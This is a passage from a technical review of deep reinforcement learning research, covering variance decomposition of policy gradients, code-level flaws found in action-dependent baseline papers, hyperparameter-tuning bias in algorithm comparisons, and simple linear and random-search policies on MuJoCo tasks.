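$$\Sigma_s = \mathrm{Var}_s\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \mid s}\big[\hat A(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]\Big)$$

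In the last two lines, $\hat A(s,a)$ is the average of $\hat A(s,a,\tau)$ over everything that could follow the action. The trajectory part, $\Sigma_\tau$, exists because the same move from the same square can lead to different returns, depending on later moves. The action part, $\Sigma_a$, comes from trying only one of the possible moves on each visit. The state part, $\Sigma_s$, comes from visiting only some of the squares.

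The function $\phi$ appears only in the action part. Once the state and action are fixed, $\phi$ is a single number, so subtracting it shifts every sample equally and does not change their scatter. Averaged over the actions in a state, the subtraction and the correction term cancel, so the state part does not change either. The best possible $\phi$, $\hat A(s,a)$, reduces the action part to zero.

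If the trajectory, action and state parts of the gradient variance are 80, 10 and 5 with an ordinary state-dependent baseline, a perfect action-dependent baseline would lower the total from 95 to 85. This has about the same effect as collecting 12% more experience. It would raise a cosine similarity of 0.10 between the estimated and true gradients to about 0.106.

### Measuring the three parts

A simulator lets researchers measure these parts separately because they can return to the same state and sample again. For the trajectory part, Tucker and colleagues drew two independent continuations from the same state and action, each giving an advantage estimate. They subtracted the product of the two estimates from the square of one, and the average of this difference over many draws gives the variance that arises after the action. Similar combinations of repeated draws give the action part and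 an upper bound on the state part.

The first test used a simulated point that has to move to a target and stay there, a task simple enough that each part of the noise could be calculated almost exactly. Without a baseline function, the action part was by far the largest. Using the ordinary value function as the baseline reduced it to far less than the trajectory part, so an action-dependent function had almost nothing left to remove.

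Tests on HalfCheetah and Humanoid used policies from several points in TRPO training. When the advantages came from the full sampled return, most of the gradient noise came from the trajectory, as on the point task. When they came from GAE, which relies partly on the value network, the noise from the trajectory shrank, and a perfect action-dependent baseline would have reduced the total noise noticeably.

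Learned state-dependent and action-dependent baselines left about the same variance, and with GAE neither did better than having no additional baseline. The learned baselines were far from perfect, and the gap between a learned state-dependent baseline and a perfect one was much larger than the gain from adding the action as an input. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that value networks were off by about half.

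### Q-Prop: a division applied to one term

These measurements showed that the three methods hardly reduced the noise, so Tucker and colleagues examined the code to find out why the methods had learned so much faster.

The Q-Prop code normalized the sampled term, subtracting the batch average $\hat\mu$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, but left the correction term unchanged:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma}\big(\hat A(s,a,\tau) - \phi(s,a) - \hat\mu\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{a \mid s}\big[\phi(s,a)\big]$$

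The published pseudocode subtracts the average but does not divide by $\hat\sigma$, so someone who read only the paper could not have noticed the mismatch.

Suppose that for one of the policy's weights the sampled term averages +3 and the correction term averages −1, so the true gradient is +2. If $\hat\sigma$ is 10 and the code divides only the sampled term, the estimate averages 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which has the wrong sign. Dividing both terms gives +0.2, which has the right sign. The size of the result doesn't matter much, because TRPO rescales each step to fit its KL limit.

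When $\hat\sigma$ is above 1, the partial division gives more weight to the critic and less to the sampled returns. The critic's term is less noisy but biased if the critic is wrong. Noisier returns increase $\hat\sigma$, so the update relies more on the critic.

Tucker and colleagues divided the correction term by $\hat\sigma$ as well, then compared this corrected version of Q-Prop with the original code and TRPO, using ten seeds for each. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the original code beat TRPO, but the corrected version only matched it. On CartPole, all three performed almost the same.

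Q-Prop's advantage over TRPO was therefore real but depended on the bias that the paper said the method avoided. However, Tucker and colleagues kept the code's default settings for every version. Those settings may have suited the biased version better, and retuning might have helped the corrected one somewhat.

The corrected version may also not be strictly unbiased. Both versions used the "conservative" form of Q-Prop, which turns $\phi$ off when the critic and the estimated advantage have opposite signs. This switch depends on the sampled action, but the proof allows it to depend only on the state.

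### Stein control variates: a poor value network and reused data

Liu and colleagues reported that their functions cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of up to a million. An action-dependent function cannot reduce the trajectory and state parts of the variance, so a reduction that large is possible only if those parts together make up less than a millionth of the total. That would be surprising in a MuJoCo task, where the trajectory part was large in the measurements above.

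The discrepancy came from the comparison method. GAE already subtracts the value network's prediction, so researchers usually add no further baseline function, and Liu and colleagues did the same. Leaving it out works if the value network is accurate. At the fork, a prediction of 0.425, half the true value, leaves gradient samples of about +0.22 for left and −0.21 for right. Subtracting a constant 0.425 more in both cases removes all of that noise, as an action-dependent function also can.

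Tucker and colleagues added a plain state-dependent function to the Stein code, and it reduced the variance about as much as the action-dependent ones. The original experiment had compared an extra action-dependent function with no extra function, so it could not show whether including the action made any difference.

The code also fitted $\phi$ to the current batch before using it to compute the gradient from that batch. The proof of zero bias requires that $\phi$ not depend on the sampled actions and returns. A large enough network can memorize each return, which makes the sampled term zero, so the update follows the memorized errors.

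Liu and colleagues had acknowledged this bias and tested whether removing it would help on Hopper and Walker2d by fitting $\phi$ to data from earlier iterations instead. The scores did not improve, and the team suggested that stopping the fitting early had prevented memorization. The test did not settle whether the bias was the reason for the gain over ordinary PPO.

Tucker and colleagues tested this on Humanoid and HalfCheetah with five seeds. When they updated $\phi$ only after the policy step, the state-dependent and action-dependent versions performed the same. The original biased code did best on Humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah. They also changed the code to compute the correction term from a fresh sample of the action, which should have reduced the noise. Performance fell, which they attributed to $\phi$ overfitting the current batch.

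### LAX: two errors in the continuous-control code

The LAX code for continuous control contained two errors. It gave LAX a different advantage estimator from the comparison method, so the two differed in more than the baseline function. It also measured the variance of a gradient estimator that neither method used, so the variance curves did not describe either method.

With both errors corrected, LAX did no better than a state-dependent baseline function on Inverted Pendulum over five seeds. Grathwohl and colleagues fixed the first error themselves, and they thank George Tucker in their paper for pointing out a bug. That version of the paper still reports that LAX solved the task in a third of the episodes. Either that figure predates the fix or the paper's runs differ from the five-seed runs in some other way.

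The errors do not affect the paper's experiments with discrete actions, which used separate code. The discrete version of the method solved CartPole in 472 episodes, while the comparison method took 1,152. Tucker and colleagues did not re-run those experiments.

### The paper without code

Wu and colleagues had not released their code when Tucker and colleagues submitted their paper, so nobody could check the fourth method in the same way. That method has no correction term to leave out of the normalization, so it cannot have an error like Q-Prop's. Wu and colleagues also made the comparison fairer by giving both functions the same number of trainable parameters and fitting them with a method that reliably finds the best parameters.

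The target-matching task in their paper is close to a best case for action-dependent functions. Every episode has one step and one state, and the reward depends only on the action, so the trajectory and state parts of the noise are both zero. Even there, the gain in learning speed was 0% with 12 action dimensions and between 9% and 12% with 100 to 2,000. A perfect function would remove the noise that each dimension receives from all the others, which should be a large reduction with 2,000 dimensions. The modest speed-up suggests that the learned function was far from perfect, or that something other than noise limited learning.

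Wu and colleagues also report consistent gains on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. Tucker and colleagues found that learned action-dependent functions did not reduce the noise on HalfCheetah, which is a reason to doubt the gain there, but their measurements did not test the per-dimension method.

Tucker and colleagues emphasize that the checks on the other three papers were possible only because the papers' code was public. The missing division, the order of the fitting steps and the mismatched estimators were all details of that code. Tucker and colleagues also released their own code in the repository *mirage rl*, which lists the exact version of each program they modified.

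### A value function that includes the time left

Since a poorly fitted value function added far more noise than ignoring the action did, Tucker and colleagues tried to improve the value function. In the standard MuJoCo tasks an episode ends after at most 1,000 steps, but the usual value network receives only the state, not the time left.

If an agent earns a reward of 5 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its discounted future reward is about 500 early in the episode, 317 with 100 steps left, and 48 with 10 steps left. The agent can be in the same state at all three points, so a network that receives only the state must predict the same value each time.

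The horizon-aware value function has two outputs, $\hat r(s)$ and $\hat V'(s)$, and combines them with the time left:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\Big)\,\hat r(s_t) + \hat V'(s_t)$$

The sum is the discounted number of remaining steps, where $T$ is the maximum episode length and $\gamma$ is the discount. The network can use $\hat r$ to predict the average reward per step and $\hat V'$ to adjust for the particular state.

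Tucker and colleagues compared four versions of TRPO on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid with five seeds. One used the standard value network, one added a state-dependent function, one added an action-dependent function, and one used a horizon-aware value function. The horizon-aware version did best on all three tasks, and the action-dependent version did not beat standard TRPO. In a separate test, the horizon-aware function also did better than giving the network the time left as an input.

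The improvement may not come from lower noise alone, because with GAE a more accurate value network also reduces bias in the advantage estimates. The experiment did not separate the two effects.

### Tasks where one action is decisive

The size of the three parts depends on the task, the policy and the network. In a MuJoCo episode of 1,000 steps, a single action usually has little influence on the total reward. Tucker and colleagues expect the action part to be larger where a single action matters a lot, as in a grid world where one wrong move takes the agent over a cliff, but they did not test such a task. If the parts were 10, 80 and 5 instead of 80, 10 and 5, a perfect action-dependent function would remove 80 of the 95 units of noise, and a learned one would remove less.

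### How the original researchers and later work responded

Four of the five researchers who wrote Q-Prop, including Shixiang Gu, also co-wrote the re-examination by Tucker and colleagues. Tucker and colleagues thank Hao Liu and Qiang Liu for help in understanding the Stein code.

By then, Gu and others had published a method that deliberately uses a biased critic. *Interpolated Policy Gradient* (2017) mixes the sampled gradient with a critic's gradient, using an adjustable weight. Its code had the same partial normalization as Q-Prop's, so the actual weight differed from the one in the paper by a factor of $\hat\sigma$. The method remained in use, and *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Vision-based Robotics* (2022) describes it as directly trading bias against variance.

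Cheng, Yan and Boots (2019), in *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods*, addressed the noise that action-dependent functions leave behind by extending the subtraction to later steps of the trajectory. They proved that their method is optimal for variance reduction under certain assumptions. It still requires a learned state-action value function, so errors in that function may limit the benefit in practice.

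The original idea also still appears in mathematical derivations. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) derives action-dependent baseline functions as a way to reduce variance without bias, which is correct when the function is accurate and the code follows the formula. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025), a paper on language-model training, reports that Tucker and colleagues found that simple state-dependent functions match or beat complex ones when value functions are well approximated. That condition is misleading, because the learned value functions in their experiments were poor and action-dependent functions still gave no advantage over state-dependent ones.

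Researchers who train language models also have to decide where to spend effort on a baseline function. *BASIS* (2026) points out that PPO's value model and GRPO's repeated answers to each prompt both take extra computation.

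## Hyperparameter tuning and how it changes which algorithm wins

Unequal tuning could explain part of the results in several of the studies above. Engstrom and colleagues ran a wider hyperparameter search for TRPO+ than for PPO, and Tucker and colleagues kept Q-Prop's default settings after correcting its code.

To tune an algorithm, a researcher picks candidate settings, trains an agent with each (a trial) and keeps the one with the best score. Testing every combination of five values for each of four hyperparameters takes 625 trials. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, counted 16 hyperparameters in deep Q-learning and 25 in Rainbow, a 2017 algorithm that adds six improvements to deep Q-learning. Nobody can test every combination of 25 hyperparameters, so many researchers tune two or three and copy the rest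 from earlier work.

### The best of fifty trials against the best of five

Suppose two methods are equally good and their settings don't matter, so scores differ only by luck and follow a normal distribution. A team tries 50 settings of its own method and 5 of the older one, trains one agent with each setting, and reports each method's best score. On average, the best of 50 scores is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 5 is 1.16 above it, so the team's method wins by about 1.1 standard deviations. Colletti and Holzinger's PPO runs on HalfCheetah had a mean score of 1,955 and a standard deviation of 312. With that spread, the false gain would be about 340 points, or 17% of the mean.

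Patterson and colleagues use the term "maximization bias" for this inflation of the best score. Averaging several runs per trial reduces it, and with five runs the false gain falls to about 0.5 s. The bias can also favour the older method, which may lead researchers to drop a useful new idea.

The standard remedy is to choose the setting on some seeds, retrain it with fresh seeds, and report only the new runs. If settings don't matter, this removes the false gain. Settings usually do matter, so a longer search also finds some that are truly better. The table compares the two cases, assuming in the second that the settings' true quality varies as much as scores vary by luck. Each score is the distance above the average trial's score.

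| Trials | Only luck differs: best score | Same setting, fresh seeds | Luck and quality differ: best score | Same setting, fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 s | 0 | 1.64 s | 0.82 s |
| 50 | 2.25 s | 0 | 3.18 s | 1.59 s |
| Lead of 50 trials over 5 | 1.09 s | 0 | 1.54 s | 0.77 s |

In the second case, half of the lead remains on fresh seeds because the longer search found a better setting. The lead still comes from 45 extra trials, not from the idea behind the method. Testing on fresh seeds corrects for luck, but correcting for the rest requires an equally thorough search for both methods.

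### Choosing on some seeds and reporting on others

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured how much scores change on fresh seeds. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, with a budget equivalent to ten full training runs. They used random search and DEHB, an evolutionary search tool that tries many settings in short training runs and continues only with the promising ones. Lower scores are better, and 500 is the worst possible.

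| Search tool | Seeds per trial | Score on tuning seeds | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| Random search | 3 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| Random search | 10 | 108.3 | 100.1 |
| DEHB | 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| DEHB | 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 |
| DEHB | 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 |

With one or three seeds per trial, DEHB scored better on the tuning seeds but far worse on fresh seeds. This shows how large the difference between tuning seeds and fresh seeds can be. It does not show that DEHB is a poor tool, since DEHB was the most consistent one in the team's later tests on harder tasks. A paper that reported its own method on tuning seeds and the older method on fresh seeds would show a large gain from that alone. Eimer and colleagues found that papers rarely state which seeds they used for tuning.

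The two-stage method has its own weaknesses. *Quantity vs. Quality* (2020), a study of tuning on two control tasks, notes that the best observed setting may not be the best one on average over many seeds. If the first stage uses ten runs per setting, it may pick a mediocre setting by luck, and 100 runs in the second stage might then produce a narrow confidence interval around that setting's mean. Patterson and colleagues point out that the two-stage method therefore tends to underestimate an algorithm's best performance and overstate how certain the estimate is. They suggest resampling the tuning runs many times, picking a winner each time, and reporting the spread of the winners' scores, so that the interval includes the uncertainty about which setting is best.

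In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) examined how many runs a reliable ranking takes. They ran four algorithms 250 times with every hyperparameter setting on six small tasks to establish the correct order. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing fewer runs from this pool and tuning each algorithm separately for each task. The table gives the share of simulated papers that ranked the algorithms wrongly.

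| Runs per setting | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These tasks are tiny for deep RL, yet 30 runs per setting gave the wrong order in more than a fifth of the simulated papers on Acrobot. A search over 625 settings with 30 runs each would take 18,750 runs per task, which few teams have the compute for on large tasks.

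### Which settings matter

Changing a single hyperparameter can decide the outcome of an experiment. In *SoK*, a review of deep RL in cybersecurity, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained PPO to defend a simulated network of 13 computers. They compared the default settings of Stable Baselines3 with three versions that each changed one setting: the learning rate, the discount factor or the clipping range. With 20 agents per version, final scores after 2.5 million steps differed drastically. Agents with a changed learning rate or discount factor were still improving when training ended, so the ranking might have changed with longer training. Of the 66 papers the review covered, 21 reported no hyperparameters and 24 reported only some, so readers cannot tell how much of those papers' reported gains came from tuning.

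Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, put more than 50 design choices into a single program and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. They divided the choices into eight groups, such as network design and normalization, and drew random values within one group at a time. They kept the other choices close to PPO's defaults, except for the learning rate, which they varied in every group. Testing one choice at a time would have missed interactions, and sampling all of them at random would have produced mostly agents that learned nothing.

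The team scored each setting by its median result across three seeds. To compare two values of one choice, they took the 95th percentile of the scores for each value, which is roughly what a researcher could expect from the best of 20 random trials.

| Choice | Finding |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | Weights 100 times smaller in the last layer raised the score on Humanoid by 66% |
| Observation normalization | Crucial on every task except Hopper |
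| Value function normalization | Crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, harmful on Walker2d |
| Discount factor and learning rate | Very strong effects, with 0.99 and 0.0003 as safe starting points |
| Learning rate annealing | Small gains, except 15% on Ant |
| Normalizing advantages in each minibatch | Little effect |
| Clipping the value function | Harmful |
| Adam or RMSprop as optimizer | Small differences, with no consistent winner |

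The starting policy is the most striking entry because papers rarely mentioned it. It is also among the code changes that Engstrom and colleagues found in PPO. They also found that a form of value normalization helped on Walker2d, whereas here it hurt. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they had switched off value clipping, which interacts with value normalization.

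The PPO objective beat five alternatives on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth, HalfCheetah. It still did best on Ant and Humanoid when the team gave each objective its own best settings. But the team kept the settings it wasn't tuning near PPO's defaults, which may not have suited the alternatives, and it says it did not aim to show that one objective is better in general.

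### The same question with 160,000 policies

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied learning from a fixed data set, including offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded rewards, and imitation learning, which copies recorded behaviour. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 data sets, half from continuous control and half from Atari, and ran up to 200 trials for each pairing of algorithm and data set.

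For every algorithm and environment, the team computed the rank correlation between each hyperparameter's value and the score across trials, then expressed each correlation as a share of the total. A few hyperparameters usually accounted for most of the total. For the ReBRAC algorithm, the top three of nine accounted for a median of 86%, compared with 33% if all nine had mattered equally.

On the 54 Atari environments in this analysis, the learning rate ranked as the most important hyperparameter for every algorithm. On the 57 continuous-control environments, the most important one was often something else, such as the discount factor for one algorithm and network width for another, and it also changed between data sets for the same algorithm. A team that tuned only the learning rate could therefore do well on Atari but miss the most important setting on a robot task.

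A rank correlation detects only effects that go in one direction. If the best value lies in the middle of the range, scores rise and then fall, and the correlation can be close to zero. Learning rates often behave this way, so the method may understate their importance in continuous control. Eimer and colleagues used a different measure on ordinary, online PPO and reached a similar conclusion, that one or two settings dominate each task but differ between tasks. The learning rate mattered most on Acrobot and the clipping range on Pendulum.

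Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of the pairings of algorithm and data set. This figure depends on how wide the search is, because including very poor values increases the spread between settings. It fell to 83% without outliers, and among the best quarter of settings the two kinds of variation were about equal. Extra seeds are therefore a poor substitute for tuning early in a search, but near the end they matter as much as further tuning.

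### Whether good settings carry over

If good hyperparameter settings carried over between tasks, researchers could tune once and reuse them. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, using about 108,000 runs. They varied 12 hyperparameters of two agents on 26 Atari games, with five seeds per setting. Both agents descend from deep Q-learning, and one is Data-Efficient Rainbow, a version of Rainbow retuned for short training. They trained the agents for 100,000 agent steps and for 100 times as long (40 million frames).

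One way to measure how much the ranking of a hyperparameter's values changes between conditions is to rank the values by final score under each condition, treating values with overlapping scores as ties. For each value, the gap between its highest and lowest rank is divided by the largest possible gap. The average over all values is the hyperparameter's inconsistency score, which is 0 if the order never changes. Suppose a batch size of 16 is best in one game, 32 is second and 64 is third, and the order is reversed in another game. The gaps are 2, 0 and 2 ranks, which become 1, 0 and 1 after division, so the inconsistency score is 0.67.

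Good hyperparameter settings mostly carried over between the two agents, where every score was below 0.5, but mostly did not carry over between the short and long training budgets. The largest changes came from the update period, which sets how often the network learns, and from a constant in the Adam optimizer meant mainly to prevent numerical errors. Agreement was worst between games. For example, the best batch sizes for Kangaroo were among the worst for Gopher.

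Part of the contrast may come from the score itself. The gap between the highest and lowest of 26 ranks tends to be wider than the gap between two ranks, even if the ranks differ only by chance, so comparing games tends to give higher scores than comparing two agents or two budgets. The reversal between Kangaroo and Gopher does not depend on this effect, but the team selected that example.

Poor transfer weakens the common practice of tuning on a few games and then testing on the full set, but shared settings can still help. Omi and colleagues collected the best 10% of trials from each environment and took the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. They tested these defaults on 25 environments not used to choose them. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the policy that produced the data, the average of the middle half of the scores was 0.47 with a standard library's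 defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults and 0.93 after full tuning. Better defaults therefore achieved half of the gain from full tuning, and the other half required tuning for each task.

### When tuning reverses the order

Omi and colleagues also ran the original code of several offline algorithms with the published settings, adapting it where necessary. Two of these, BCQ and IQL, keep the policy close to the recorded actions in different ways. On 49 data sets, BCQ beat IQL, but IQL came out ahead in the team's own tuned comparison. The tuned agents also used different code, so the reversal may not be entirely due to tuning. The team chose among trials by running the policies in the live environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

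In continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms was slower to approach the ranking after 200 trials. A team could therefore find strong hyperparameters for each algorithm and still report the wrong winner. On Atari, by contrast, the ranking was mostly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

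Adkins and colleagues defined a measure of how much an algorithm relies on tuning for each task. They first put scores on a common scale, where 0 is the 5th percentile of all results on that task and 1 is the 95th. With $\Gamma(e,h)$ as the scaled score of setting $h$ on task $e$, the sensitivity of an algorithm over a set of tasks $\mathcal{E}$ is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \Gamma(e,h)$$

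The first term is the average score when each task gets its own best setting. The second is the average score of the best single setting for all tasks. Suppose there are three settings and two tasks:

| Setting | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Tuning each task separately gives 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.95. The best single setting, B, gives 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

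The team applied this to PPO and six variants, each with a different form of normalization. They tested 625 settings of four hyperparameters on five robot tasks in Brax, a simulator that runs on GPUs. They ran each algorithm 200 times per setting and task, more than 4.3 million runs in total, so a setting was unlikely to come out best by luck.

None of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered hyperparameter sensitivity. All three ways of normalizing the advantages raised both the score and the sensitivity. The score rose more than the sensitivity with the standard method, which normalizes each minibatch, but less than the sensitivity with the two that divide by a range of recent returns.

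The score with one shared setting equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so it falls if the sensitivity rises more than the tuned score does. PPO with either of the two range-based methods would therefore beat plain PPO when researchers tune each task separately, but lose to it when they use one setting for all tasks. Both methods came from DreamerV3, whose developers recommended them partly because they make tuning easier.

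The results apply to five similar tasks and a coarse grid, in which neighbouring values mostly differed by a factor of ten. The variants mostly kept their order relative to plain PPO when the team left out any one task. The results partly conflict with those of Andrychowicz and colleagues, who found that normalizing advantages per minibatch hardly mattered. Adkins and colleagues had switched off reward scaling, so the size of the advantages probably varied more between tasks, leaving more for normalization to correct.

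The team also counted how many hyperparameters a researcher must tune per task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score, which sensitivity does not measure. For some variants, tuning three of the four hyperparameters was enough. For others, the score rose almost steadily with each additional hyperparameter tuned. Whether plain PPO or one of the range-based variants scored higher depended on how many hyperparameters the team tuned.

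### What counts as a fair comparison

Researchers can give two methods an equal chance in several ways, and the choice can change the winner.

Running both methods with their published defaults takes less compute than tuning them and shows what performance a user would get without tuning. Patterson and colleagues consider this reasonable for comparing two software packages, since the defaults are part of each package. It is a poor way to compare algorithms, because the developers of a new method may have chosen its defaults on the tasks in the comparison, while the older method's defaults came from other tasks or shorter training. Defaults can also change the task. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL end an Atari training episode when the agent loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. In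 Castro's tests with deep Q-learning, this option had a large effect on the score.

Giving each method the same number of trials removes the advantage a method gets when its best result comes from fifty trials and its competitor's comes from five. But six trials can cover a single hyperparameter well, while a three-by-two grid covers two hyperparameters only thinly, and someone still has to choose the ranges. Researchers also know their own method best and have often spent months adjusting it. Patterson and colleagues call this the designer's curse and advise putting extra work into the comparison method, even if that might give it a small advantage.

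A better search tool can also find better settings in the same number of trials. Eimer and colleagues retuned IDAAC, an algorithm for video games with randomly generated levels, which its developers had tuned with 810 runs. Using only 16 runs, the search tool DEHB achieved an average rank of 1.7 on three games, compared with 2 for the original settings. Algorithms being compared should therefore be tuned with the same search tool as well as the same budget.

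Giving each method equal computing time makes more sense when one method's runs take much longer than the other's. A method that takes twice as long per run gets half as many trials, as it would for a user with a fixed computing budget. The speed of the code and the hardware then affects the ranking, and Eimer and colleagues advise using comparable hardware for all runs. The result shows which method is better on that budget, but a slow method might still reach the higher score with more trials.

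The strictest option is to use one hyperparameter setting for all tasks, as in Patterson and colleagues' cross-environment benchmark. They try every setting a few times on every task, put the scores on a common scale, choose the setting with the best average, and rerun it many times. Averaging over tasks makes the choice less noisy, so the search needs fewer runs. On six small tasks, deep Q-learning looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with one shared setting it did worse than random actions on CliffWorld and LunarLander. They also used the method to compare two kinds of exploration noise for DDPG on 28 control tasks and found no meaningful difference.

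Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude from their Atari results that no single hyperparameter setting will ever perform strongly in all environments. Someone controlling one robot would tune for that robot and has little reason to care about a shared setting. The result of tuning a shared setting also depends on the set of tasks, since one unusual task can pull the setting away from what suits the others.

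Needing less tuning is an advantage in itself, especially when each trial is expensive or runs on real equipment, but showing this is different from showing a higher score. If a new method leads when both methods get 5 trials but not when both get 50, it is easier to tune but no better at its peak. Plotting the best configuration's score on fresh seeds against the number of tuning trials would show this. Needing less tuning does not justify a comparison in which the new method received more trials than the old one.

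Showing that an algorithm is easy to tune is harder than showing that it scores well. Patterson and colleagues note in their guide to experimental design that showing ease of tuning requires testing a wide range of closely spaced hyperparameter values, possibly on several tasks. Showing that an older method fails on a problem also requires a thorough search of its settings, whereas one good setting is enough to show that a new method works.

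## Random search and TD3+BC: simple methods that matched complex ones

Tuning two methods equally shows which does better on a benchmark, but not whether a much simpler method would do as well. Two teams tested simpler methods on MuJoCo's simulated robots in 2017 and 2018, and a third did so in 2021 for offline RL, which learns only from recorded data.

### Linear policies on the MuJoCo tasks

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, replaced the neural network with a linear policy. Each joint's torque is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, plus a constant and random noise. The Hopper needs only 33 weights and 3 constants. They also tried a random-features policy, which passes the state through a fixed layer of random sine functions and trains only the weights after it. They trained both policies with the natural policy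 gradient, using three seeds, and compared the results with scores on OpenAI's website for networks trained with TRPO.

| Task | Linear | Random features | Network (TRPO) | Episodes to threshold, linear | Episodes to threshold, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 362 | 361 | 131 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 3,466 | 3,590 | 3,668 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,810 | 6,477 | 4,800 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
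| Walker2d | 4,881 | 5,631 | 5,594 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,980 | 4,297 | 5,007 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 5,873 | 6,237 | 6,482 | 79,800 | 87,000 |

The threshold is 90% of the linear policy's final score. The linear policy beat the network only on Swimmer, but it never scored more than 21% below it. Removing the random noise from actions at test time raised every score for the linear and random-feature policies. The random-feature policy then beat the network on five tasks instead of three, so the number of wins depends on how the policies are tested.

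Rajeswaran and colleagues attributed part of the result to the tasks. Every episode starts from nearly the same position, and in several tasks it ends when the robot falls. A policy therefore only has to work in the few states along one walking cycle. A small push made the trained walker fall, and it could not get up. The team built harder versions in which the robot starts from varied positions, sometimes lying on the ground, and episodes do not end early. On the harder walker task, a policy with 500 random features did best and a neural network came second. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but with a less efficient gait.

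### Random search, step by step

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, kept the linear policy and dropped the policy gradient. Their algorithm, augmented random search (ARS), changes the weights at random and moves towards the changes that raised the return. The weights form a matrix $M$, which starts at zero, and the actions contain no noise. Each update has five steps:

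1. Draw $N$ random matrices $\delta_k$ of the same shape as $M$. Each is a direction in which the weights could move.
2. For each direction, run one episode with the weights $M + \nu\delta_k$ and one with $M - \nu\delta_k$, where $\nu$ is a small number. Record the two returns, $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$.
3. Rank the directions by the better of their two returns and keep the best $b$.
4. Move the weights along the directions that remain, using the formula below.
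5. Update the running statistics that the policy uses to normalize the state, as in PPO's code.

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left(r_k^+ - r_k^-\right)\delta_k$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the $2b$ returns. Suppose the algorithm tries two directions and keeps one. The first gives returns of 1,200 and 1,000, and the second gives 700 and 900. The algorithm keeps the first, for which $\sigma_R$ is 100, and moves the weights by $2\alpha\delta$. Multiplying every return by ten would not change the step.

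Basic random search is at least 50 years old, and each of the three additions solved a practical problem. The spread of returns on Humanoid grew so much during training that, without division by $\sigma_R$, the steps at iteration 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start. The team could not train a linear policy on Humanoid without normalizing the states. Dropping the worst directions cut the episodes needed on Walker2d from 89,600 to 24,000.

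### Scores against TRPO, PPO and SAC

The table gives the highest average return each method reached within a given number of steps. Mania and colleagues read the other methods' scores off the plots in earlier papers, so those figures are approximate.

| Task | Steps | Random search | TRPO | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | 120 | 110 | – |
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | 2,000 | 2,300 | – |
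| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | 0 | 1,900 | – |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | 1,000 | 3,500 | – |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | 1,250 | – | 3,000 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | 800 | – | 3,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | 1,800 | – | 11,500 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | 0 | – | 2,500 |

Random search beat PPO on three of four tasks and SAC on two, but SAC scored more than twice as high as random search on HalfCheetah. TRPO's Hopper score is lower after two million steps than after one million because the two scores come from different papers.

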